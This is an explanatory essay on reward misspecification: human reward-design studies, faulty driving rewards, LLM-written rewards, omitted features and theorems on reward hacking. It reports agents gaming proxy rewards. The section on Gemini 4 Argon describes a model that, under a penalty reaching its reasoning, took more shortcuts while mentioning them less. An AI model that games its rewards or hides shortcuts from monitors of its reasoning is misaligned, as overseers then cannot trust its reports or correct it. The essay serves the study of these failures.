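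The researchers first tested this with 30 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They wrote the true reward for a grid world and showed participants only the route it produced. Participants used sliders to set the weights of different types of terrain, trying to reproduce that route. Each participant worked on the same five grids, first one at a time and then all together. The researchers then tested the resulting weights on 100 randomly generated grids.

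A second experiment, with 60 people, used a simulated robot arm moving around a table, a vase and a person. Its reward had four features, which measured the distance from the robot's hand to the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table.

On average across the two experiments, designing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also found it much easier. In the grid world, the average rating for speed and ease of use rose from 2.35 to 5.49.

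Some of this gain could have come from the inference rather than the separate rewards. Ratner and colleagues checked by applying the same kind of inference to the single reward that each participant had designed for all the environments. This reduced regret in the grid world, as expected, but separate design still did significantly better, both there and with the robot arm. So the separate rewards probably contained more information about the true reward, perhaps because participants made fewer compromises on each small problem.

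The researchers then ran three follow-up studies in the grid world, each with 80 new participants. One varied the size of the feasible reward sets. Participants spent less time on a grid with a large feasible set, which makes sense, since many slider positions produce the right route. But large feasible sets led to higher regret on new grids. Regret was highest when the individual sets and their overlap were both large, and lowest when both were small.

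Quick tuning is weak evidence that the reward weights are correct, because it may only mean that almost any weights produce the right behaviour. A hard environment takes longer to tune but rules out more wrong weights. The number of training environments is therefore a poor measure of how well they determine the reward, since ten easy ones could leave a larger feasible set than two hard ones.

The advantage of separate design was also clearest when feasible sets were large. With small sets, its regret was still somewhat lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

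The next study varied how many of the five terrain types appeared in each grid. Separate design tended to do better when each grid contained three or four types, and the two methods did about equally well with two or five. With two terrains, the trade-off is trivial with either method. With all five, the designer must set every weight for each grid, so dividing up the task saves little effort. The evidence is weaker than in the main experiments. After a strict correction for 28 comparisons, only the difference in ease of use remained significant, although the planned comparisons also supported an advantage in time and regret.

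A realistic set of environments probably falls near the middle of this range. Ratner and colleagues point out that a self-driving car would rarely meet every kind of weather, traffic and road in one place. However, their method infers a single linear reward, so it would miss any interaction between terrains that never appeared in the same grid.

In the last follow-up, participants worked with three, five, seven or nine grids. Separate design led to lower regret and was easier with every number of grids, but it saved a significant amount of time only with five grids. Across all the follow-up studies, it took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret. These gains are smaller than those in the main experiments, and are probably a better guide to what a designer could expect from an arbitrary set of environments.

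Unlike real designers, all of these participants could see the desired route and had a complete list of the relevant features. The experiments therefore measure only the difficulty of finding the weights, whereas Alice also had to remember that overnight flights mattered.

### Four numbers and thirty experts

Booth and colleagues asked experts to design reward functions for a domain small enough that a reward function could list every combination of features. The domain is a version of Singh and colleagues' grid world, where a creature must avoid hunger but cannot eat while thirsty. Food is in one corner and water is in another. The creature is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and on each of its 200 steps it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

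The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty. It can therefore represent any interaction between the two conditions, and no other combinations of them exist.

Thirty experts from four US research universities, most of them doctoral students, each had an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. The food and water moved to new random corners each time a participant trained a new agent, and the reward function was supposed to work for all 12 placements.

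With the food and water at adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions (83%) led to the right behaviour, but only 14 (47%) did with them at opposite corners. So 16 of the experts (53%) failed to encode the task, and at least 11 of them had written a reward function that worked when the corners were adjacent. Poor training does not explain the failures, because Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each reward function directly.

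One participant submitted these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −0.05 | +0.5 |
| Not hungry | +0.5 | +1.0 |

The reward functions look sensible because the reward rises whenever one of the creature's needs is met. They work when the food is at an adjacent corner. When the food is at the opposite corner, the policy with the highest reward is to never eat.

A rough calculation shows how the distance between food and water can change which behaviour earns more reward. Suppose the creature eats for about ten steps at +1 per step before it becomes thirsty, walks to the water at −0.05 per step, and walks back at +0.5 per step. In the smaller of the two grids that Booth and colleagues used, the food and water are three steps apart in the best layout and nine in the worst. The round trip earns an average of 11.35/16, or about 0.71 per step, in the best layout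 and 14.05/28, or about 0.50, in the worst. Staying at the water and drinking earns nearly 0.5 per step. On a nine-step walk, the creature also has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it reaches the food, which makes staying the better choice.

The harder layout gives the reward function no new inputs, because all four combinations also occur in the easy one. Only the time the creature has to spend in each combination changes. A new environment can therefore also expose a mistake by changing these times, and checking a list of combinations would not catch it.

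Participants may not have seen the harder layouts, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Four of the 12 placements put food and water at opposite corners. If all placements were equally likely, someone who trained four agents had about an 80% chance of seeing at least one of these. Perhaps some participants saw the agent fail in these layouts and blamed the learning algorithm, which they could also change.

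Booth and colleagues offer another explanation, based on what participants said as they worked. Most participants (83%) chose numbers by ranking how good each situation was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. Even noticing this did not always prevent mistakes. The participant who submitted the numbers above remarked during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to collect reward at the water instead of looking for food.

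Booth and colleagues also found that experts overfitted their reward functions, but this result concerns learning algorithms and their settings, not new terrain. Twenty-two participants tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. When the researchers trained agents with standard algorithms, 15 of these participants (68%) had rejected a reward function that did much better than the one they submitted.

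A larger computational experiment supports the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. They ranked them again after changing the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, or the learning rate, which sets how quickly the agent revises its estimates. The correlation between the old and new rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. A designer who watches a trained agent is therefore judging the reward function and the learning algorithm together, so a good result is not good evidence about the reward function alone.

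Both results come from one small grid world, so the percentages could be quite different elsewhere. But a reward function with 20 features seems unlikely to be easier to get right.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Published reward functions show similar faults. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, and examined ten of them in detail with help from their authors. The eight groups that described how they designed their reward function had all written a linear reward and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily.

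Knox and colleagues compared a trajectory in which a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Staying parked is clearly better, but of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both returns, seven gave the crash a higher return.

They then asked how often a car could crash before its return from driving fell below its return from staying parked. If p is the probability of completing a trip safely, the two are equal when

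G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

where G is the return. Suppose a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. The equation gives p = 5/6, so driving has the higher return as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres.

None of the nine published reward functions required the car to drive as safely as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would score driving higher than staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for those drivers. The comparison is unfair to only one of the nine, which came from a racing game.

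Tuning by trial and error is good at removing mistakes that change the behaviour designers see, but this mistake rarely does, which is probably why they missed it. Engineers tune a driving reward by watching a car drive, and as long as it keeps moving and looks competent, they have no reason to compare its return with that of a parked car. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in these reward functions, and suggest that the designers would have noticed and removed them.

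Small crash penalties can help an agent learn to drive. A beginner crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty the agent may correctly learn that it should not drive at all, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting with a better policy, or with a small penalty that is raised to its proper value as the agent improves. If the designer never raises the penalty, it stays fitted to a beginner's skill.

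In at least 13 of the 19 papers, the reward function covered the style of driving as well as its results, for instance by rewarding cars for staying near the centre of the lane or penalising them for changing lanes. Knox and colleagues point out that a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The two features interact, because a lane change that would otherwise be a nuisance is good driving when it gives that pedestrian more room. A designer who tuned on quiet roads would see only the benefit of the penalty, just as Alice could not find an upper limit for her penalty until an overnight flight was worth taking.

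The problem seems to have persisted. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers driving, lists failure to account for context as one limitation of the reward functions it examined and recommends context-aware rewards.

### Scoring a reward function by how it ranks behaviour

Instead of watching only what the agent chooses, a designer can check how the reward function ranks a whole set of trajectories, including bad ones. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, developed a score for this called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the coefficient measures how well the reward function's ranking agrees:

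σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ counts pairs that only the reward function scores as equal, and Y₀ counts pairs that only the person considers equal. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Alice ranks her three tuning flights B, A, C, but the tuned reward function ranks them B, C, A. The two rankings agree on two pairs of flights and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. This low score would have drawn her attention to the overnight flight, even though the agent chose correctly.

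A perfect score is less informative. The reward function with weights of −2 for a stop and −3 for an overnight flight ranks the tuning flights B, A, C, exactly as Alice does, so its coefficient is 1. But it still ranks F highest among the new flights, and choosing F has a regret of $2. Muslimani and colleagues similarly warn that if all the ranked trajectories come from one region of states and actions, the score may not reveal errors in other regions.

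The coefficient seems to help people choose between reward functions. In a study with 11 practitioners, which again used the hungry and thirsty creature, participants picked the better of two reward functions 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient.

Designing a reward function is harder than choosing between two. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight reward weights in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent lands a spacecraft between two flags. Agents trained with the resulting reward functions reached the landing pad 20% of the time if the designer had worked without the coefficient, and 63% of the time if the designer had seen it after each change. The two groups had only five and six people, so the size of this difference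 is very uncertain. Tuning also remained slow, with participants adjusting the weights about 50 times without the coefficient and 44 times with it.

The agents in this study were landing in the environment the designers had tuned for, so the study does not show whether the better reward functions would also do better in a new environment. A theorem in the same paper gives reason for caution. The researchers turned the coefficient into a training objective for learning a reward function from human comparisons. They proved that the best-scoring reward functions are exactly those that order every compared pair correctly, when the comparisons are error-free and the objective is taken to the limit where it matches the coefficient exactly. The objective gives no basis for choosing among these reward functions.

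This again gives a feasible reward set, built from comparisons instead of chosen trajectories. The set will often be smaller, because ranking three flights gives three pairwise comparisons, while choosing one gives only two. But it can still contain reward functions that differ on flights Alice has never ranked.

### Reward functions written by language models

Large language models can now carry out much of the tuning loop. In Eureka, a system described in the robot learning survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a language model writes a reward function in code, reads a summary of how training went, and revises the code. Its reward functions did better than those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

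A language model's first attempt at a reward function is often poor. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that the average candidate fails, so a designer needs several runs to find a good one. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), Wang, Tang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write rewards for small puzzles in which an agent must, for example, find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time.

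In that puzzle, agents trained with the model's first attempts succeeded 58.3% of the time on average, but success varied enormously between attempts. The average rose to 97.6% when the researchers gave the model training results and warnings about common mistakes, and let it revise its code up to three times. The benefit of revision alone is less clear. In a later comparison, Haiku, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro received the same warnings before their first attempts, and none of the six differences between revised and unrevised rewards was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

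Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, describe a similar mistake in a task where a robot must open a pair of scissors. The language model rewarded the robot for having the scissors open, so the robot held them slightly open and collected reward without finishing the task. They argue that language models tend to include features that only correlate with success, and they trained a separate model of cause and effect to filter these out.

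Faults like these are visible during training, so a person or a program that checks the results can catch them. A language model that revises its code until the training score is high would, like Alice, miss faults that don't appear during training. It might do better if it includes features that a person would forget, such as overnight flights, which a well-read model could easily think of. But it couldn't determine from the training score what weight to give them.

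Neither Wang and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested this, because in both studies the language model wrote a new reward function for each task or environment. Writing a new reward function is a reasonable way to avoid reusing an old one, provided somebody notices that the situation has changed. A household robot, for example, would have to detect that the baby has fallen asleep and that vacuuming now needs a new reward function.

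An earlier experiment did reuse the same reward functions in new environments. In *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote reward functions for a simulated self-driving car. People watched pairs of clips of the resulting driving and chose the better one. GPT-4 then modified or combined the most successful functions. The process ran for seven rounds, with 16 new functions in each.

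The researchers took the best reward function into two new simulated environments and trained new policies there from scratch. The first had marked lanes and a completely different landscape, but similar traffic. The second had heavier traffic, with several cars actively manoeuvring. In both, REvolve's reward function led to better driving than one from Eureka or one designed by experts. These are the results for heavier traffic, where fitness is a hand-written measure of driving quality:

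| Source of the driving | Fitness | Average steps driven, out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert-designed reward | 0.48 | 71 |
| Eureka reward | 0.57 | 99 |
| REvolve reward | 0.68 | 135 |
| Human driver | 0.75 | 1,000 |

In the environment with new traffic, the human driver completed every run, but REvolve's car lasted less than a seventh as many steps, even though their fitness scores were close. In the first new environment, where the landscape was new but the traffic was familiar, the car averaged 1,146 out of 1,500 steps. The new landscape therefore impaired its driving much less than the new traffic did.

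The experiment cannot show that the reward function failed to generalise to heavier traffic. Hazra and colleagues suspect the car's vision system, which sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, and a better reward function would not fix that. They could tell the two explanations apart by evolving a new reward function in heavy traffic and using it to train a car with the same vision system. If that car drove much further, the original reward function was at least part of the problem.

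## Features left out, and features that stop going together

The agent that bought flights for Alice had the right list of features but one wrong weight. The list can also be wrong. It may omit something the designer cares about, or include a feature that matched the right one in the training environments but later stops matching it. Either fault may have no effect on behaviour during tuning, and the agent's search for higher reward tends to make both more harmful.

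### What a reward function returns for a rabbit

Suppose the household robot can cross a room in two minutes by driving over a sleeping rabbit, or in four by going around the rabbit. The true reward is −1 per minute and −50 for hitting the rabbit, so the short route is worth −52 and the long one −4. The designer never thought about animals, but the reward function still gives the collision a value that depends on how the designer built the function.

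As before, the collision adds nothing to the score if the rabbit affects no feature. If camera software has to classify the rabbit, the collision gets the score for a class the software already knows. Most classifiers divide 100% of the probability among their known classes, so they always have a most likely class to choose.

The designer might instead have fitted a regression. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for hitting a cushion, which has a hardness of 0.2, and 8 points for hitting a vase, which has a hardness of 0.9. The straight line through these two cases is reward = 1 − 10 × hardness, which gives a bonus of half a point for hitting a rabbit with a hardness of 0.05.

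| Treatment of the rabbit | Score for hitting it | Proxy reward, short route | Proxy reward, long route | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feature for it | 0 | −2 | −4 | 48 |
| Classified as a cushion | −1 | −3 | −4 | 48 |
| Classified as a vase | −8 | −10 | −4 | 0 |
| Regression on hardness | +0.5 | −1.5 | −4 | 48 |

The robot avoids the rabbit in only one case, and only because vases happen to be expensive. The regression is the worst of the four because it gives a half-point bonus for hitting the rabbit, and the robot would drive up to 30 seconds out of its way to get it. With the other faulty versions, the robot hits the rabbit only when it is in the way. We can work out the regression's behaviour from its straight-line formula, but a neural network's extrapolation is much harder to predict.

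### A robot that cleans three rooms

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) considers a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy reward leaves out only the kitchen, it never ranks one set of rooms above another that the owner prefers. If it also leaves out the bedroom, it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, with scores of 1 and 0, although the true rewards are 1 and 2.

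Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under each reward function. Coarse weights can cause the same problem as missing ones. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives each room 1 point is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy gives 2 points for cleaning the attic and bedroom and only 1 for the kitchen, although the owner would rather have the kitchen clean. Roughly, a designer can omit details if all of them together matter no more than any single detail the proxy includes. The rabbit can't be omitted under this rule because it alone matters more than at least one of the included details.

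A hackable proxy doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. A robot with enough time may clean all three rooms even if the proxy omits some of them. The attic-only proxy causes regret when the robot has to choose between rooms, for example because its battery lasts long enough to clean either the attic or the two rooms downstairs, but not both.

The safe proxy also becomes unsafe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, so it scores 0.5 under both reward functions. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. Its proxy reward is lower (0.4), but its true reward is higher (1.4). Skalse and colleagues prove that if we allow every policy that mixes actions at random, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them scores all policies the same. Considering only policies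 with a high proxy reward doesn't remove the problem.

This is a very demanding standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Two reward functions fail it if they rank any two policies differently, even if training would never lead from the better policy to the worse one. Failing it therefore rules out a general guarantee of safety, but doesn't show a designer how much harm an omission will cause.

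### Using up whatever the reward omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a stronger conclusion by assuming more about the world. They assume that a person cares about L attributes of the world and that more of any attribute is better, but the robot's proxy reward depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy reaches its maximum, or increases the proxy without limit.

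If the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true reward is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

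To illustrate the optimisation, suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, that revenue stays equal to engagement, and that diversity stays equal to well-being.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

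At first, optimising the proxy also raises the true reward. The system starts with plenty of diversity and little revenue, so giving up some diversity for revenue is worthwhile. A designer who tested the system only briefly would have seen both rewards rise. After the true reward peaks, the loss of diversity outweighs each further gain in revenue. The final step raises the proxy by only 0.14 but lowers the true reward by 1.86.

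The loss in this example is limited because attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns cases where they can fall much further. Optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push the true reward to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. They prove that this holds exactly when, for every u, the set of feasible states with a true reward of at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. One way to meet the condition is for every attribute to have diminishing returns, becoming less valuable relative to the resources it uses as the robot adds more of it.

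The argument depends mostly on the assumptions that the robot optimises fully and that the omitted attributes compete with the rewarded ones for resources. A rabbit in a room that the robot has no reason to enter is safe, even though the reward function ignores it. But a robot in a home can gain time or space by harming many things its designer left out, so such competition is probably common.

One remedy is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute as it was. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a true gain, but the robot has to avoid affecting a long and partly unknown list of attributes. Another remedy is for the designer to change the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the true reward gained per unit of resources spent on it, and show that a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes increases true reward for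 a while. In the example, revenue and engagement are the most sensitive at the start, at 0.5 compared with 0.07 for diversity and well-being. All four sensitivities are equal at the best point and their order reverses after it, so the designer should change the proxy at that point.

This guarantee requires that the robot waste no resources and not change the world faster than the designer can react. If the robot can waste resources, the best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately. The two remedies work better together. If the designer keeps updating a proxy made of the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all others constant, the world converges to the best possible state. This requires knowing how sensitive each attribute is, so the method would help more with well-being, which the designers knew about but could not measure, than with something nobody thought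 of, such as a rabbit.

### A spoon without food

An omission has a different effect when a program learns the reward function from data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied reward functions learned from comparisons of trajectories. A neural network assigns each trajectory a total reward r, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that this formula predicts which trajectory of a pair is better:

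P(B is better than A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Tien and colleagues labelled the comparisons with a known true reward, so they could measure how well agents trained on the learned reward did the real task. In one task, a simulated robot arm feeds a person with a spoon.

When the reward network's input included the food, the agent succeeded 97% of the time. Without that input, the agent brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded only 4% of the time. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. The agent can therefore learn the task without observing the food, as long as the reward it learns from depends on the food.

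Leaving out the food feature also changed how the network weighted other inputs. It gave extra weight to the remaining features, including the spoon's distance from the mouth, and to a joint angle and parts of the arm's movement that have no bearing on the true reward. These were correlated with successful feeding in the training data, so the network used them to make up for the missing food feature.

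### Features that matched only in training

Amodei and colleagues give an example of two features that can stop going together when a designer rewards one of them. An office cleaning robot normally uses bleach in proportion to how much it cleans, so bleach consumption seems a good measure of its work. If the designer bases the reward on bleach consumption, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. The correlation existed because cleaning was the only reason to use bleach, and the new reward function adds another reason.

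The feeding robot shows that this can happen with a measure that seems reasonable. Even when the network could observe the food, it learned a reward based on the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, when it should have used the distance between them. The two are equal when the spoon is in front of the face, so bringing it closer reduces both. But when the spoon is 10 centimetres behind the mouth, the distance is 10 and the difference is −10. The learned reward therefore kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and moved behind the person's head. Most trajectories in the training data approached from the front, so this mistake hardly affected the predictions.

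Tien and colleagues found similar failures in two other tasks, reaching for a target and scratching an itch. They trained the reward networks on 52,326 comparisons and tested them on held-out comparisons.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

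In every task, the agent that failed scored higher on the learned reward than the agent trained on the true reward (277 versus 124 in feeding), so poor training of the agents does not explain these results.

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. In the training data, faster movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, and the network learned a small positive weight on speed. This weight did little harm at ordinary speeds, but the agent could spin much faster than any arm in the data, and at those speeds the speed term outweighed everything else in the learned reward.

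Deleting the irrelevant features helped a great deal in the reaching task, where performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features Tien and colleagues left in. It did not help in the feeding task, because the spoon's position is relevant and the network had simply learned the wrong relationship.

Scratching was harder still. A scratch counts only if the robot touches the itch, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network had all the information it needed to learn this interaction but failed, even with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant features. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues supplied a ready-made feature for whether the robot had scratched. As in the earlier case of braking distance, the right feature removed the need to discover an interaction.

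*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls mistakes of this kind *reward confusion*. The learned reward itself is wrong, unlike in goal misgeneralisation, so even an agent that optimised it perfectly would do the wrong thing.

### Testing a reward function on cases made by hand

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a mistaken feature before it caused any harm. In their grid world, a goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the block and 0 otherwise. They trained a neural network to predict this reward from an image taken before each step and one taken after it.

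The network predicted the reward well in this environment, but when the researchers measured which pixels affected its output, the second image accounted for almost all of the effect. The agent covers the goal block when it gets there, so the goal had always been hidden exactly when the agent had reached it. The researchers suspected that the network had learned to reward the absence of a visible goal, and made some images by hand to check.

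| Hand-made case | True reward | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Agent on one of two goals | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals added | 1 | Large and negative |

The last case also shows how arbitrary a regression's output can be outside its training data. The training images contained at most one visible goal, and the network lowered the reward further for each extra goal.

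In a new environment with a goal in each of the two corners, agents trained with this learned reward function did almost exactly as well as agents trained with the true one. The learned reward values were wrong, but reaching a goal still left fewer goals visible and so still earned more than not reaching one. Michaud and colleagues point out that the learned reward would fail badly in an environment with an object that removes all the goals, because the agent would go to that object and earn no true reward.

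Their tests on video games also show why strange output from a learned reward function is weak evidence that the function is bad. In Seaquest, the learned reward depended mainly on the score displayed on the screen, and it became much noisier when the researchers removed the display. Without the display, agents trained on the learned reward scored 540 points on average, down from 712. But agents trained on the true reward dropped from 1,746 to 934, a proportionally larger fall, so removing the display seems to have made the game harder to learn for reasons other than the noisier reward.

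Hand-made cases are therefore good for finding out which feature a reward function uses, but the designer also has to ask whether anything the agent can do would separate that feature from the right one. The cases are also hard to think of. Michaud and colleagues had a clue from the pixels, and their game was simple enough that they could write down the correct rule.

### A penalty that reached a model's reasoning

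Two features can also stop occurring together during training, while the environment stays the same. Google reported an example in October 2026, when it released its language model Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalised the model for taking shortcuts, meaning solutions that earn reward without properly doing the task. The penalty was accidentally based partly on the reasoning the model wrote out before answering.

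Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that indicate a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

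If the 26% is a fair measure of the increase in shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1), while acknowledged ones fell by about 10%. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown.

At the start, the model usually wrote about the shortcuts it took. It could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and training favoured the second. Some evidence suggests that the penalty caused this. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept writing about shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This evidence is small-scale, though, since the run with the penalty was small and not part of any production model.

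### Why high average accuracy does not protect

A reward function can have a very small average error and still be unsafe to optimise. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 equally common trajectories have exactly the right reward, and the function overrates the remaining one by 100 points. The average error is only 0.1, but an agent that searches for the highest reward will probably choose the overrated trajectory, because the extra 100 points put it at the top of the ranking.

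We can work out how much protection a small average error gives. Let ε be the average size of the error on a test sample. A trajectory that makes up a share p of the sample can have an error of at most ε/p, since otherwise it would push the average above ε by itself. The agent chooses a worse trajectory over the best one only if the reward function overrates the first or underrates the second by enough to close the gap between them. This gives

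regret ≤ ε/p_best + ε/p_chosen

With ε = 0.1, regret is at most 2 points if each trajectory makes up a tenth of the sample, but it could be as high as 200 if each makes up a thousandth. If the chosen trajectory never occurs in the sample, regret has no upper limit.

High test accuracy protects against reward misgeneralisation when the test sample includes everything the agent might do, often enough. Such a sample is hard to collect when the agent is good at finding unusual behaviour. For example, the comparisons used to test the reward networks included few or no cases of a spoon behind the head or an arm spinning at top speed.

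The experiments by Tien and colleagues support this. Some reward networks with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than networks that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy. Adding random mistakes and other kinds of noise to the comparisons also made behaviour much worse, while accuracy stayed high. Compared with the network trained without noise, the networks trained with it were closer to the true reward on the data used for reward learning, but further from it on the states that the optimised agents visited.

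Tien and colleagues tried one way of penalising the agent for straying too far from the training data, but performance became even worse. The penalty relied on another learned network, which the agent could also exploit. They suggest that other versions of the penalty might work.

Even a small, systematic error in people's judgements can be enough to make a learned reward function fail. People tend to value a situation partly for what it will lead to. The owner of a household robot might be pleased to find it beside a dirty floor with a clean mop, because cleaning normally comes next. A reward function learned from the owner's judgements could then reward being ready to clean, and the robot might stand there indefinitely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a small example in which a person's judgements mix the value of an outcome with the value of getting closer to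 it. It proves that even a slight mixture can give the policy with the highest learned reward a negative true reward. The proof does not show how often real judgements lead to losses this severe.

### Sudden failures in more capable agents

If an agent exposes these mistakes by searching for reward, better searchers should expose more of them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine faulty proxy rewards in a video game and in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward. In some tests they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions or the quality of their observations.

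With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned a lower true reward. In four of the five, the true reward dropped abruptly when the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour.

In a task where cars joined a motorway, the true reward was based on short journeys and the proxy on average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car from the slip road by slightly slowing the traffic. Larger ones learned to stop the car before it merged. The many cars already on the motorway kept moving quickly, which raised the average speed, but the people on the slip road were stuck. High average speed and short journeys had gone together until an agent was capable enough to achieve high average speed without short journeys.

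In the pandemic simulation, the proxy reward counted public health and the economy but left out the political damage done by restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. But they did so when there was little visible sign of infection, which the true reward penalised as politically damaging.

Faulty weights were less harmful than faulty features in these experiments. Only one of the four proxies with the right features and wrong weights led to a lower true reward, compared with four of the five that used different features or measured them in too narrow an area. With only nine proxies, all chosen by the researchers, the evidence is only suggestive. It fits the theory, since an agent still gets some reward for preserving a feature whose weight is slightly wrong, but loses no reward by sacrificing a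 feature that was omitted.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies were simply bad measures of the true reward, and found that most were not. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated across trajectories, both early in training and at the end, in all but one of the four environments tested, where the correlation was negative. So a designer cannot rely on a strong correlation, especially one measured on the behaviour of a weaker agent.

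*Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds this into a definition of reward hacking. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base policy. Avoiding hackability in this sense is easier than under the definition by Skalse and colleagues, because the proxy and the true reward may disagree as long as the designer is still better off than under the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the reward functions its method repairs are not hackable in this sense.

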